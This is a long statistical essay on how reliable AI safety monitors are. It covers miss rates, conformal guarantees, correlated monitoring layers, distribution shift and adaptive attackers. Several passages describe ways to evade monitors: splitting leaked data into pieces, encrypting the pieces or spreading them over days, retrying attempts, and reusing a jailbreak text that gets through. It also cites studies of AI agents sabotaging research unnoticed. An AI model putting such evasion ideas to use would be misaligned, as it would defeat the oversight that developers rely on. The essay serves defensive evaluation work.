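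Double misses are rare, so the method needs a lot of data. Lee and Ren's formula requires at least 400 pairs to fall inside their neighbourhoods, even if the monitor misses nothing. If each neighbourhood contains 10% of dangerous cases, only one pair in a hundred falls inside, so the developer needs about 80,000 dangerous cases. Even then, the guarantee doesn't identify which neighbourhoods have high miss rates.

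### Searching for groups that nobody named

Only named groups get their own guarantees, so the earlier problem of leaks in many small pieces can recur within a named category such as "data leaks". Listing these leaks as a separate group fixes this case, but the same problem can occur within the new group.

Diagnostics can help developers find such groups. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, train a second classifier to predict errors from the input. For a monitor, this classifier would be trained to predict which dangerous cases the monitor misses. If every input had the same 5% chance of a miss, no classifier could do better on average than always predicting 5%. If a classifier clearly does better on cases it wasn't trained on, the misses follow a pattern.

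One version of their measure estimates the average distance between an input's miss rate and the target. In the earlier example, where an easy group and a hard group shared a single threshold, the miss rates were 0.1% and 9.9%, so a perfect classifier that knew only the group would give an estimate of 4.9 percentage points.

The measure gives a lower bound, apart from sampling error, because a better classifier might find a pattern that this one missed. It can therefore show that a monitor fails on some kinds of input, but a result near zero doesn't rule this out. A monitor that always gives the same text the same score has a miss rate of 0% or 100% for each text, so at an overall miss rate of 5% the true value is 9.5 points, whatever estimate the diagnostic gives. For such a monitor, the useful question is whether the misses have something in common that a developer can describe.

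In one test, Braun and colleagues generated data with eight features, only one of which affected the error rate. They knew that coverage differed from its 90% target by an average of 9.8 points. With 1,500 test cases, their measure estimated this difference at 9.1 points. An older measure that first sorts inputs into clusters gave 1.6 points, almost the same as the 1.4 points it gave for predictions with no conditional failure. Another older measure, which searches for the worst slice of the data, indicated a failure whether or not there was one.

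The choice of classifier matters too. On eight real data sets, all tables of numbers and categories, the clustering approach recovered on average about a third of the largest deviation that any method found, while the best classifiers recovered more than 70%. For text, Braun and colleagues recommend a strong text classifier, but they didn't test one. The classifier also has few misses to learn from. If a monitor misses 5% of 1,000 dangerous test cases, the classifier has only 50 examples.

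When a diagnostic finds a pattern, the developer can name it as a new group, but needs fresh dangerous cases to set or test that group's threshold.

### How inspectors make claims by crack size

Engineers who inspect aircraft engines for cracks have a similar problem. With non-destructive methods such as ultrasound or fluorescent dye, some cracks are much harder to find than others. An average detection rate would depend on the mix of cracks in the test, so the engineers state the rate for each crack size.

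The standard guidance is the US Department of Defense's handbook *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), which ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023) still references. The handbook defines the probability of detection, POD(a), as the share of flaws of size a that inspectors can expect to find. The size at which POD reaches 90% is called a90. Since a test can only estimate a90, engineers report a larger size, a90/95, which exceeds the true a90 in 95% of similar experiments. According to the Department of Defense, such a test is meant to determine the largest crack the system can miss rather than the smallest it can find.

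AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, from an online handbook on aircraft that can tolerate damage, describes two ways to support such a claim. One is to test cracks of many sizes and fit a curve. Suppose inspectors find half of all 1 mm cracks and 90% of 2 mm cracks, so the odds of detection rise from 1:1 to 9:1. A common type of curve assumes that each doubling in size multiplies the odds by the same factor. At 4 mm the odds would then be 81:1, a detection rate of 98.8%, even if nobody had tested a 4 mm crack. Results at one size can therefore support claims about another, but those claims depend on the curve having the right shape.

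The other way is to test flaws of a single size. NASA guidance refers to a method that requires 29 flawed specimens to show at least 90% detection with 95% confidence. If the true detection rate were only 90%, inspectors would find all 29 flaws with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. With 28 specimens the probability would be 5.2%, which is above the 5% that 95% confidence allows. The same calculation gives 59 cases when the limit on the miss rate is 5% instead of 10%.

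Finding all 29 flaws of one size supports a claim about that size only. Engineers can extend the claim to larger flaws only if they know that detection doesn't get worse as size increases. The specimens must also be comparable. ASTM's statistics column, *Data Points*, warns that a claim for a given size may be unsound if the probability of detection varies between trials.

Averages can mislead in this field too. In one example in the military handbook, analysts wrongly pool data from four engine disks. The resulting curve gives an a90/95 of 132 thousandths of an inch (3.4 mm) but doesn't describe any of the four disks. The Department of Defense also considers it unacceptable to test a manual method with only the best inspector, because the claim has to apply to everyone who will inspect.

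### Is there a comparable measure for AI monitoring?

AI monitoring doesn't seem to have an established measure of difficulty equivalent to crack size. The military handbook allows properties other than size, such as chemical composition, but requires a clear definition and an unambiguous measurement. Targets with similar measurements should produce similar output from the inspection equipment. The Department of Defense says this matters especially for shapeless targets such as corrosion, and dangerous transcripts may be more like corrosion than cracks.

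The measure of difficulty has to come from the case itself or from a source other than the monitor. The monitor's own suspicion score predicts detection perfectly, since every case at or above the threshold is caught, but it can't serve as the measure because nobody knows a new attack's score in advance.

The amount of harm is easier to define in some cases, for example as the number of customer records an agent leaks, but it is a poor guide to how hard the leak is to detect. An agent could upload 10,000 records openly or hide them in an image, and a monitor might give the two transcripts very different scores. The time human experts need to spot the problem may be a better measure of difficulty, but it is expensive to collect, and the cases that are hard for a monitor may differ from those that are hard for people.

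A measure of difficulty is more plausible within one narrow type of attack. A developer could have an agent leak similar files in one, two, four, eight or sixteen pieces, and record how often the monitor catches it. If the monitor caught all of 29 independently produced leaks in eight pieces, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of such leaks. To claim at least 95% with the same confidence, the developer would need the monitor to catch all of 59. Results for leaks in fewer pieces would show whether they are easier to catch, and a fitted curve could estimate the number of pieces at which detection falls below 90%.

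A company would learn more about this attack from such a claim than from an overall miss rate, but the claim would hold only while the attack's other features stayed the same. Unlike a crack, an attacker can adapt to the inspection method. An attacker who learned that the monitor catches leaks split into eight pieces could encrypt the pieces or spread them over several days.

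## From a miss rate to the number of misses in one deployment

The operator of a monitor has to deal with actual missed cases and false alarms, and their number depends on the traffic as well as on the monitor. Suppose a monitor with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate watches 10 million conversations, and one in 100,000 is dangerous. Then there are

- 10,000,000 / 100,000 = 100 dangerous conversations
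- 0.05 × 100 = 5 expected misses
- 0.01 × 9,999,900 ≈ 100,000 expected false alarms.

The monitor catches about 95 dangerous conversations, but only one flag in about 1,050 is genuine. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each flag, finding those 95 takes more than 3,300 hours. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems. It concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a system's performance because break-ins are rare.

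The number of misses also depends on how common each kind of danger is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that a 1% failure rate does far more damage in a common category of harm than in a rare one. It multiplies models' failure rates by how often each category appears in a collection of real conversations, and finds that even rough estimates of these frequencies can change how the benchmark results should be read.

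### How much the number of misses varies

Five is only the expected number of misses. If the true miss rate is exactly 5% and the dangerous cases are independent, the chance that the monitor catches all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

A developer with only a marginal guarantee doesn't know that the true rate is 5%. In the running example, with 99 dangerous calibration transcripts and the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, the true rate follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution. For any given rate p, the number of misses among m new dangerous cases is binomial. Averaging over the possible values of p gives a beta-binomial distribution:

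P( j misses ) = C(m, j) · ∫ pʲ (1 − p)^(m − j) f(p) dp.

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m, f is the density of the Beta distribution, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. For m = 100 and j = 0, the result is

(95 · 96 · 97 · 98 · 99) / (195 · 196 · 197 · 198 · 199) ≈ 2.9%.

*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) derives the same distribution from ranks alone. A new score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 gaps left by the 99 calibration scores. Five gaps are below the threshold and 95 are above it, so the monitor catches the first new case with probability 95/100. If it does, that case's score splits one of the upper gaps in two, so the chance of catching the second case is 96/101, then 97/102 for the third, and so on up to 194/199 for the hundredth. Multiplying these hundred fractions and cancelling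 gives the formula above.

If the monitor misses the first case, the new score splits a lower gap instead, and the chance of missing the second case rises from 5% to 6/101, or 5.9%. Misses cluster this way, as described earlier, because every case uses the same threshold. The correlation between any two misses is only about 0.01, but over 100 cases it nearly doubles the variance of the number of misses.

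The table shows the effect for 100 dangerous cases. The expected number of misses is five in every row.

| Basis for the 5% | Chance of no misses | Chance of ten or more misses |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal guarantee, 19 calibration cases | 16.0% | 16.3% |
| Marginal guarantee, 99 calibration cases | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Marginal guarantee, 999 calibration cases | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| True miss rate of exactly 5% | 0.6% | 2.8% |

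The weaker guarantee makes both a perfect record and a very bad one more likely. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with independent cases and a marginal guarantee of α, the chance of no misses among m cases is at least (1 − α)ᵐ. For continuous scores, the chance approaches this value as the calibration set grows. Marques calculates that 1,806 dangerous calibration cases give a 95% chance that the long-run miss rate is within one percentage point of 5%. With that many calibration cases, the shared threshold adds little to the ordinary variation between deployments.

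A calibration-conditional guarantee also lowers the expected number of misses. Setting the threshold at the second-lowest of the 99 scores gave 95% confidence that the miss rate was at most 5%. With that threshold, the developer should expect two misses among the 100 dangerous cases, and the chance of no misses is about 25%.

Promising no misses takes much more data. If the threshold is the lowest of n calibration scores, the monitor catches all m new cases exactly when the lowest of all n + m scores belongs to a calibration case. This has probability n/(n + m), so a 95% chance of catching all of 100 new cases requires 1,900 dangerous calibration cases and a very low threshold.

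*Conformal Tradeoffs* recommends using a beta-binomial distribution to plan for a future batch of traffic, and keeps this planning separate from exact statements about a fixed monitor's error rate. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, the distribution can also help find bugs, because the code probably contains a mistake if average coverage over many random splits of real data doesn't match the simulated average.

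### What it means when the monitor stays silent

A 5% miss rate doesn't mean that an unflagged conversation has a 5% chance of being dangerous. That chance also depends on the base rate b, the share of all conversations that are dangerous. If r is the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

P( dangerous | no flag ) = br / ( br + (1 − b)(1 − f) ).

With r = 5% and f = 1%, the odds that a conversation is dangerous fall by a factor of about 20 when the monitor doesn't flag it, whatever the odds were before. If one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, an unflagged one has about a one in two million chance of being dangerous. That chance is about one in 2,000 if the base rate is 1%, and 4.8% if the base rate is 50%.

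When a weaker monitor raises no flag, that is weaker evidence that a case is harmless. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 harmless ones. If 1% of cases were sabotaged and the same rates applied, 1.6% of flags would be correct, and an unflagged case would still have about a 0.7% chance of being sabotaged. The auditors had been told to assume that half of the cases were sabotaged, and the paper warns that they might behave differently under a different assumption.

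Nobody knows the base rate of dangerous AI behaviour well. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models predict unethical actions before they happen, uses a base rate of 8%. This is roughly the share of user requests that are malicious, and the paper acknowledges that it isn't the rate at which models misbehave. A base rate of 8% would put the chance of danger in an unflagged conversation at 0.44%, almost 9,000 times the chance at a base rate of one in 100,000.

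The operator can't work out the number of dangerous conversations from the number of flags alone. If the false-alarm rate were 1.001% instead of 1%, there would be about 100 more false alarms, as many as there are dangerous conversations. Reviewers could instead read every flagged conversation, find 95 dangerous ones, and divide by the recall of 95% to estimate that there were 100 in total. But this assumes that the stated recall holds for the operator's own traffic. If the monitor never catches a certain type of attack, that type won't appear among the flags, however common it is.

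Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations avoids this assumption, but finding rare cases takes a very large sample. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing dangerous, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of dangerous ones is 0.03%. Among 9.9 million unflagged conversations, that limit allows up to about 3,000 misses.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate risks that are too rare for small tests to reveal. They measure how likely each request is to produce a given harmful behaviour, and find that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of requests. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. The method helps with harm from the model's own rare failures, but its forecasts still depend on which requests people send.

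A whole month without a flag that a reviewer confirms can be stronger evidence. If five dangerous conversations took place and the monitor had an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the probability of missing all five would be about three in ten million. But if the five were copies of the same text, and the monitor had a 5% chance of missing that text, the probability would be 5%.

### Repeated attempts

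If a monitor has a 5% miss rate and its misses are independent, an attacker who can keep trying will eventually get past it. The probability that at least one of r attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95ʳ, which is 40% for ten attempts and 90% for 45. The monitor will have flagged about 43 of those 45 attempts, so the outcome depends on how the operator responds to flags. If the first flag closes the attacker's account and the attacker can't open another, the attacker has only a 5% chance of getting anything through, because the monitor has to miss the first attempt.

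Real attempts are rarely independent, because attackers change their prompts after each failure and a new reply may depend on earlier ones. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) study how many replies a language model generates to a prompt until one is unsafe. If the replies are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, this number follows a geometric distribution with an average of 1/p. But their method allows any dependence between replies to the same prompt, and gives a lower limit on the number of attempts that holds for a stated share of new prompts.

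An unsafe reply with a probability of one in a million per attempt will probably not appear in a small test. A test of ten attempts would reveal it only about once in 100,000 tests. An attacker with thousands of accounts can make far more than ten attempts.

A deterministic monitor gives the same verdict every time it receives the same text. Suppose all 100 dangerous conversations in the deployment are copies of one jailbreak prompt, drawn at random from the population used for calibration. The expected number of misses is still five, but the monitor has a 95% chance of missing none and a 5% chance of missing all 100. An attacker who finds one text that gets through can share it, and the miss rate for everyone who uses it is 100%.

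A monitor based on a language model usually gives the same verdict when it judges the same case again. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, had three language models judge about 100 agent actions twice, first in batches of ten and then one at a time. The two verdicts agreed on whether to let the action through in 88% to 94% of cases. Asking the same monitor again therefore reduces misses much less than getting independent verdicts would.

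Repeated harmful steps can also make detection more likely. Suppose an agent needs three harmful steps to complete a task, and a flag on any of them stops it. If the monitor has an independent 5% chance of missing each step, it misses all three with probability 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If a shared cause, such as a harmless-looking description of the task, means that it misses either all three or none, the probability stays at 5%. A run with one harmful step gives the monitor only one chance, and a flag after the last step may come too late. False alarms also add up over the steps of a harmless run, as in Gao's example.

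### Combining layers

Developers often use several monitors so that one can catch what another misses. If either monitor can raise the flag, a dangerous case gets through only when both miss it:

P( both miss ) = P( first misses ) × P( second misses, given that the first missed ).

Multiplying the two stated miss rates gives the correct combined miss rate only if the second monitor does as well on the cases the first one missed as on dangerous cases in general. But the cases one monitor misses are often hard for others too.

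Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of dangerous cases. Multiplication gives a joint miss rate of 0.25%. Now suppose that 4% of dangerous cases use a disguise that fools both monitors, and that each monitor independently misses another 1.04% of the remaining cases. Each still has an overall miss rate of 5%, but the joint rate is

0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104² ≈ 4.0%,

which is 16 times as high as multiplication suggests. Among 100 dangerous conversations, the operator should expect four misses instead of 0.25.

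Yang measured this overlap on 560 dangerous agent actions. One layer was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for suspicious patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The rule layer missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. Multiplying those rates gives an expected 1.4% missed by both, close to the 1.3% that both missed. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, the same calculation gives 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%. Each judge missed 59 actions, and 29 of these were the same.

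Using judges from different companies gave no clear improvement. A layer's own miss rate also did not predict how much the layer would add. For example, an extra set of rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed.

Yang found no correlation between the failures of rules and judges on the pooled data, but his formal tests could not establish that the two fail independently. On another team's collection of risky code, where every layer missed most cases, their failures overlapped considerably more. None of the experiments included an attacker who adapted to the monitors, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. In an area that its rules didn't cover, the rule layer missed 53% of dangerous actions, so it let through about half of what the judges missed there.

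Yang's results also depend on how he counted requests for human review. One judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if such a request counted as a catch, and 9.8% if it didn't. The lower figure applies only if someone reviews these cases in time.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show how much this overlap matters. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they always fail together. Dung and Mai discuss methods for making AI systems safe rather than monitors, and they tentatively conclude that many of these methods share ways of failing.

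If the second monitor checks only the cases that the first one flags, as in OpenAI's two-tier monitor for biological risks, a dangerous case gets through when either stage misses it. The formula for two monitors then doesn't apply. If the first stage misses 5% of dangerous cases and the second misses 5% of those it receives, the combined miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75%. But the second check reduces false alarms, as in Claude Code's two-stage check. If either monitor can flag a case on its own, false alarms increase. Two monitors with a 1% false alarm rate each could produce up to 200,000 false alarms among the 10 million conversations.

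### How much harm one miss can do

Whether five misses are acceptable depends on what each one could cause. An operator may accept five rude replies. But if any miss could help someone release a dangerous pathogen, a 5% miss rate means the monitor has a one-in-twenty chance of missing a single attempt, and will almost certainly miss at least one of 100 independent attempts. Dung and Mai argue that catastrophic risks require an extremely high level of safety, and doubt that any single method can provide it.

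To keep the chance of any miss among 100 such attempts below 1%, the true miss rate would have to be about 0.01%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 dangerous test cases with no misses. Collecting that many realistic and sufficiently different cases would be hard for most catastrophic harms.

A much higher miss rate can be tolerable if the harm requires many steps and one flag is enough to stop it. Suppose an attacker needs ten steps, and the monitor misses half of all harmful steps. If the misses are independent, the chance of completing all ten without a flag is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000.

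An attacker who can keep starting again can overcome this protection. With 1,000 fresh attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 62%. The protection also depends on the steps being different enough that the monitor has a real chance of catching the attack at each one. If 10% of attackers know a disguise that hides every step, at least 10% of them will get through, however many steps the attack takes.

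## When deployed traffic differs from the calibration data

The calculations for a single deployment took the stated miss rate as given. The guarantees behind such a rate assume, with few exceptions, that dangerous cases in deployment come from the same source as the labelled ones. One exception is Gibbs and colleagues' method, which covers reweighted traffic. The assumption is doubtful for AI monitors from the start, because developers rarely collect dangerous cases by sampling real traffic at random, and it becomes more doubtful as models, tools and users change.

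### Where labelled dangerous cases come from

Before a developer can label a dangerous case, someone has to find it or write it. Most found cases are ones that an earlier monitor, a reviewer or a user noticed, so they over-represent dangers that are easy to notice. Suppose an earlier monitor caught 80% of dangerous transcripts, and the developer tests a new monitor only on those. The new monitor misses 1% of them, but it would miss half of the transcripts that the old one missed. The test result is 1%, while the true miss rate is

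0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%.

More cases from the same source would only make the developer more confident in the 1%.

Testers write the attacks they can think of, which may be cruder or more ingenious than real ones, so the measured miss rate may be too low or too high for deployed traffic. Anthropic's 7% miss rate came from attacks built to find weak points, and the rate on real traffic could be lower.

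Written cases also tend to resemble each other. Suppose 60 test transcripts consist of 20 variations on each of three ideas, and the monitor catches them all. If the monitor always treats variations on one idea alike, the developer has effectively tested only three cases. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is then 63%, compared with 4.9% for 60 independent cases.

Graders also make mistakes, and some of these don't break the guarantee. In the running example, suppose four of the 99 transcripts labelled dangerous are actually harmless and have the four lowest scores. The fifth-lowest score is then the lowest among the 95 truly dangerous transcripts, so the average miss rate is about 1% instead of 5%. However, these labelling errors also cause extra false alarms.

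Graders can also make the opposite mistake and label a dangerous transcript harmless, which drops it from the calibration and test sets and can hide a miss. Suppose graders overlook 5% of dangerous transcripts, and the monitor misses all of these but only 1% of the rest. The measured miss rate is 1%, but the true rate is about 6%. If the graders' mistakes were independent of the monitor's, the measured rate would still be right. That independence is hard to count on when a language model does the grading, since Yang found that two language-model judges shared about half of their misses.

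Deployment does little to correct these errors. A false alarm goes to a reviewer, who can see that it was false, but a missed case raises no flag, and often nobody looks at it unless harm follows. An operator who computes the miss rate only from dangerous cases confirmed by reviewing flags will always get 0%, because the monitor flagged every one of them.

Even a perfect random sample goes out of date. A new model may word its replies differently, a new tool gives agents new ways to cause harm, and new customers bring other languages and tasks. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect of such drift in data on Australian electricity use, where the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target over a long stretch of time.

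### How far the miss rate can move

If the developer can bound how much the distribution of dangerous cases has changed since calibration, they can also bound the miss rate in deployment. One simple bound uses the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. For a fixed threshold, "the monitor misses the case" is one such event, so the miss rate in deployment is at most the calibration miss rate plus the distance. For example, a distance of 3% can raise a miss rate of 1% to as much as 4%.

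A new attack that replaces 3% of the dangerous cases and always gets past the monitor comes close to this limit. The miss rate becomes 0.97 × 1% + 3%, or 3.97%. The added 3 percentage points don't shrink with the original miss rate, so a monitor that missed only 0.01% of cases before the change could still miss about 3% afterwards.

The same bound applies to the marginal guarantee when the calibration cases and the new case are independent. Barber and colleagues prove a more general bound that doesn't require independence and also covers methods that train and calibrate on the same data. Their bound depends on how much the distribution of the whole data set changes when a calibration case and the new case swap places. For independent cases, that change can be almost twice the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions, so a distance of 3% could add as much as 5.9 percentage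 points to the bound on the miss rate.

The other bound uses ratios. It assumes that each type of dangerous case makes up at most B times as large a share in deployment as in calibration, and that the cases within each type stay the same. Misses of each type are then at most B times as common, so the overall miss rate is at most B times as high. If B is 3, a 1% miss rate can rise to at most 3%.

A developer can set a stricter threshold to allow for the difference between deployed traffic and the calibration data. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) describes an earlier method that calibrates to α/B instead of α, where α is the promised limit on the miss rate and B is an upper bound on the factor by which the shift can raise that rate. To promise a miss rate of at most 5% when B = 3, the developer needs a limit of 1.67% on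 the calibration population. Establishing that limit with 95% confidence takes at least 179 dangerous cases, compared with 59 for a 5% limit.

The next table compares the two limits for a monitor that starts with a 5% miss rate.

| Change among dangerous cases | Limit from total variation | Limit from the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A new attack replaces 3% of cases | 8% | none |
| One type grows from 0.05% to 1% of cases | 6% | 100% |
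| One type grows from 20% to 40% | 25% | 10% |
| One type grows from 5% to 40% | 40% | 40% |

The last row matches the earlier example, in which the monitor missed every leak made in small pieces and nothing else. At the company where such leaks made up 40% of dangerous transcripts, the miss rate did reach 40%, so neither bound can be tightened without knowing more about the monitor. The ratio gives no limit for a new type of attack, because it is infinite for any type that never occurred in the calibration population.

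These bounds are useful only if someone can justify the value used for the distance or the ratio. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that estimating total variation is impractical without the two probability densities, which nobody has for agents' transcripts. Barber and colleagues show that the bound needs only the distance between the distributions of scores, which is never larger than the distance between the distributions of transcripts. Changes in the traffic that don't affect the scores therefore don't count.

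*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance instead of total variation. For a monitor, this is the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the share of dangerous cases that score below the threshold in the calibration data and the share that do in deployed traffic. In one of the paper's examples, the total variation bound can't guarantee 90% coverage at any setting, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound can for large samples.

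But estimating either distance requires labelled dangerous cases from deployment, and with those the developer could count the monitor's misses directly. Even if the developer knew the calibration distribution exactly and found no difference in a sample from deployment, they would need about 1,700 dangerous cases to rule out a harmful difference of more than three percentage points with 95% confidence, using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. If the monitor caught all of 74 independent dangerous cases from deployment, the developer could set an upper limit of 4% on its miss rate with the same confidence.

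### Reweighting the calibration cases

If the developer knows exactly how the population has changed, weighted conformal prediction can correct for the change. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced the method, which weights each calibration case in proportion to its likelihood ratio (its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the calibration population).

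Let w₁, …, wₙ be the weights of the dangerous calibration cases and w the weight of the new case. The threshold is the highest calibration score t for which

( total weight of calibration cases scoring below t + w ) / ( w₁ + … + wₙ + w ) ≤ α.

If no calibration score meets this condition, the monitor flags the case. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rule. The proof changes only slightly. In the original argument, the new case was equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that under a shift, the chance that it is a particular case is proportional to that case's weight. The monitor misses the new case only if it is among the lowest-scoring cases that together carry at most a share α of the weight, which happens with probability at most α.

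Suppose 10% of dangerous transcripts in the calibration population are in Portuguese, including nine of the 99 in the calibration set, but at one company the share is 50%. Each Portuguese transcript then has a weight of 5 and every other transcript a weight of 5/9, so the 99 calibration cases have a total weight of 95. A new Portuguese transcript adds 5, which is 5% of the new total of 100. That uses up all the weight allowed below the threshold, so the monitor has to use the lowest calibration score as its threshold. For a new transcript in another language, up to seven non-Portuguese calibration cases may score below the threshold, but no Portuguese cases may.

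For a monitor, the method needs the ratio among dangerous cases. The developer calibrates only on dangerous cases, so a change in how often they occur needs no correction. If the chance that a given text is dangerous stays the same in deployment, the ratio among dangerous cases is proportional to the ratio in all traffic. The method needs the ratio only up to a constant factor, so in principle the developer could estimate it from unlabelled traffic.

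Reweighting the calibration data could work for a few broad features such as language, if danger is as common within each language as before. It can't work for cases that testers wrote, because those never came from traffic. Unlabelled traffic also contains almost no information about rare dangers. If one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, replacing every dangerous conversation with a new kind changes the overall distribution by at most 0.001 percentage points. If a new attack doesn't appear in the calibration population, no weights can make up for its absence.

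The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it holds on average over possible calibration sets and not necessarily for the one a deployment used. Pournaderi finds that weighting generally makes the true miss rate vary more from one calibration to another, because a few heavily weighted cases can determine the threshold. In the worst case, m calibration cases are worth only as much as m/B cases without a shift, where B is the largest ratio.

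His main example has a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and about 1% of deployment, so its members have a weight of about 21. One earlier method keeps each calibration case with a probability proportional to its weight. It would keep about 48 of 1,000 cases, too few for a 5% limit with 95% confidence. Because the selection is random, two analysts with the same data would also get different thresholds.

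Pournaderi proves that the loss from ordinary weighting depends mainly on the average ratio among the 5% of deployed cases with the highest ratios. In the example that average is 5.2, so the loss is about a quarter of what one would estimate from the maximum ratio of 21. His bounds still need an upper limit on the ratio, and he warns that the largest ratio in a sample does not provide one.

A developer who doesn't know the ratio can still give recent cases more weight. Barber and colleagues analyse weights that the developer fixes in advance, for example by making each case count slightly less than the one after it. The bound on lost coverage is then a weighted average of the differences between old cases and the new one, so giving less weight to cases that differ a lot reduces it. If nothing has changed, the original guarantee still holds. But the developer has to judge which cases are out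 of date, and the bound can be calculated only if someone can put an upper limit on the remaining differences.

### Adjusting the threshold during deployment

Online methods make no assumption about how deployment resembles calibration. They change the threshold continually in response to errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a simple version called quantile tracking. For a monitor, the update after each dangerous case is

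new threshold = old threshold − η(e − α),

where e is 1 if the monitor missed the case and 0 if it caught it, and η is a step size. With a 5% target and η = 0.1, a miss lowers the threshold by 0.095 and a catch raises it by 0.005, so one miss cancels out nineteen catches.

If scores and the starting threshold lie between 0 and 1, the monitor's miss rate over the first N dangerous cases is within (1 + η)/(ηN) of the target. For η = 0.1, this margin is 11 percentage points after 100 dangerous cases and one point after 1,100. The bound holds for any sequence of cases, even one an opponent chooses.

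The guarantee holds only for the average over the whole period. In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) point out that a correct long-run average does not ensure reliable coverage at any particular time. A monitor could meet a 5% miss-rate target without reading any cases if it flagged nineteen dangerous ones and ignored the twentieth. The misses could also fall on the most harmful cases.

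Angelopoulos and colleagues report that quantile tracking with a fixed step size can be erratic even when all cases are independent and come from one source. The current threshold's miss rate keeps swinging between values near 0% and near 100%. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate and the scoring method also settles, the miss rate settles at the target. However, a monitor with very small steps reacts slowly to a new attack.

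*Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) applies the same idea directly to decisions. The system has a setting that controls how cautious it is, as Overman and Bayati explain in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). After every action, it observes a loss between 0 and 1 and becomes more cautious if the loss is above the target, or less cautious if it is below. The average loss then converges to the target or less, as long as cautious enough settings keep losses low within a fixed number of steps. A monitor that can block every action would usually meet this condition.

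This limits harm as a share of all actions, whereas a miss rate is a share of the dangerous ones. If one action in 100,000 is dangerous, a 5% limit on harmful actions is met without any monitor. Letting through only 5% of the dangerous actions would require a target of one harmful action in two million. With the same step size and range as before, the margin in the quantile-tracking bound would take 22 million actions to shrink to that target.

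All these methods also require feedback on their errors, which in some settings arrives quickly. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use an online method to predict race car collisions. The car's actual path shows a moment later whether the prediction was right. They assume that the monitor has the exact positions of the car and the obstacles.

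A monitor for AI outputs seldom gets such feedback. If the operator learns only about the dangerous cases that the monitor caught, quantile tracking raises the threshold after each catch. With the numbers above, 200 catches raise it from 0 to 1.

Partial feedback helps less than one might expect. Suppose the operator learns about every catch but discovers only a share q of the misses, at random. The method balances the errors it knows about, so the true miss rate settles around

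α / ( α + q(1 − α) ).

When an operator's records show a miss rate equal to the 5% target, the true rate is 9.5% if the operator discovers half of the misses and 34% if it discovers one in ten.

### Attackers and models that respond to the monitor

The changes in dangerous cases considered so far were unrelated to the monitor's mistakes, but an attacker may look for those mistakes. If a monitor misses 1% of past dangerous cases and an attacker sends only the kinds of cases it misses, the miss rate is 100%. The ratio bound allows this because the missed cases have become 100 times as common. The average miss rate on past cases therefore doesn't limit how often such an attacker can evade the monitor.

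*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) develops theory for inputs that people alter in response to a model, and bases many of its results on total variation distance. These results are informative when the alterations are small or settle into a stable pattern. If an attacker moves all traffic into the monitor's blind spots, the distance is close to 100% and the bound guarantees nothing.

For an adaptive attacker, the useful quantity is the worst case within a search budget b:

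V(b) = the highest probability, over all strategies costing at most b, of getting a dangerous input past the monitor.

The attacker's budget may cover time, money, computing power and the number of attempts they can make before the operator closes their account. It also matters how much the attacker knows about the monitor and whether they can see its verdicts.

Tests can't easily show that V(b) is low, although they can show that it is high. Suppose a developer hires 59 independent testers, gives each of them ten hours, and none gets anything past the monitor. Counting each tester as one case, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of comparable testers would succeed in ten hours. This doesn't put an upper bound on V(b), because a strategy that none of them tried might succeed every time. It also doesn't cover an attacker with a thousand hours.

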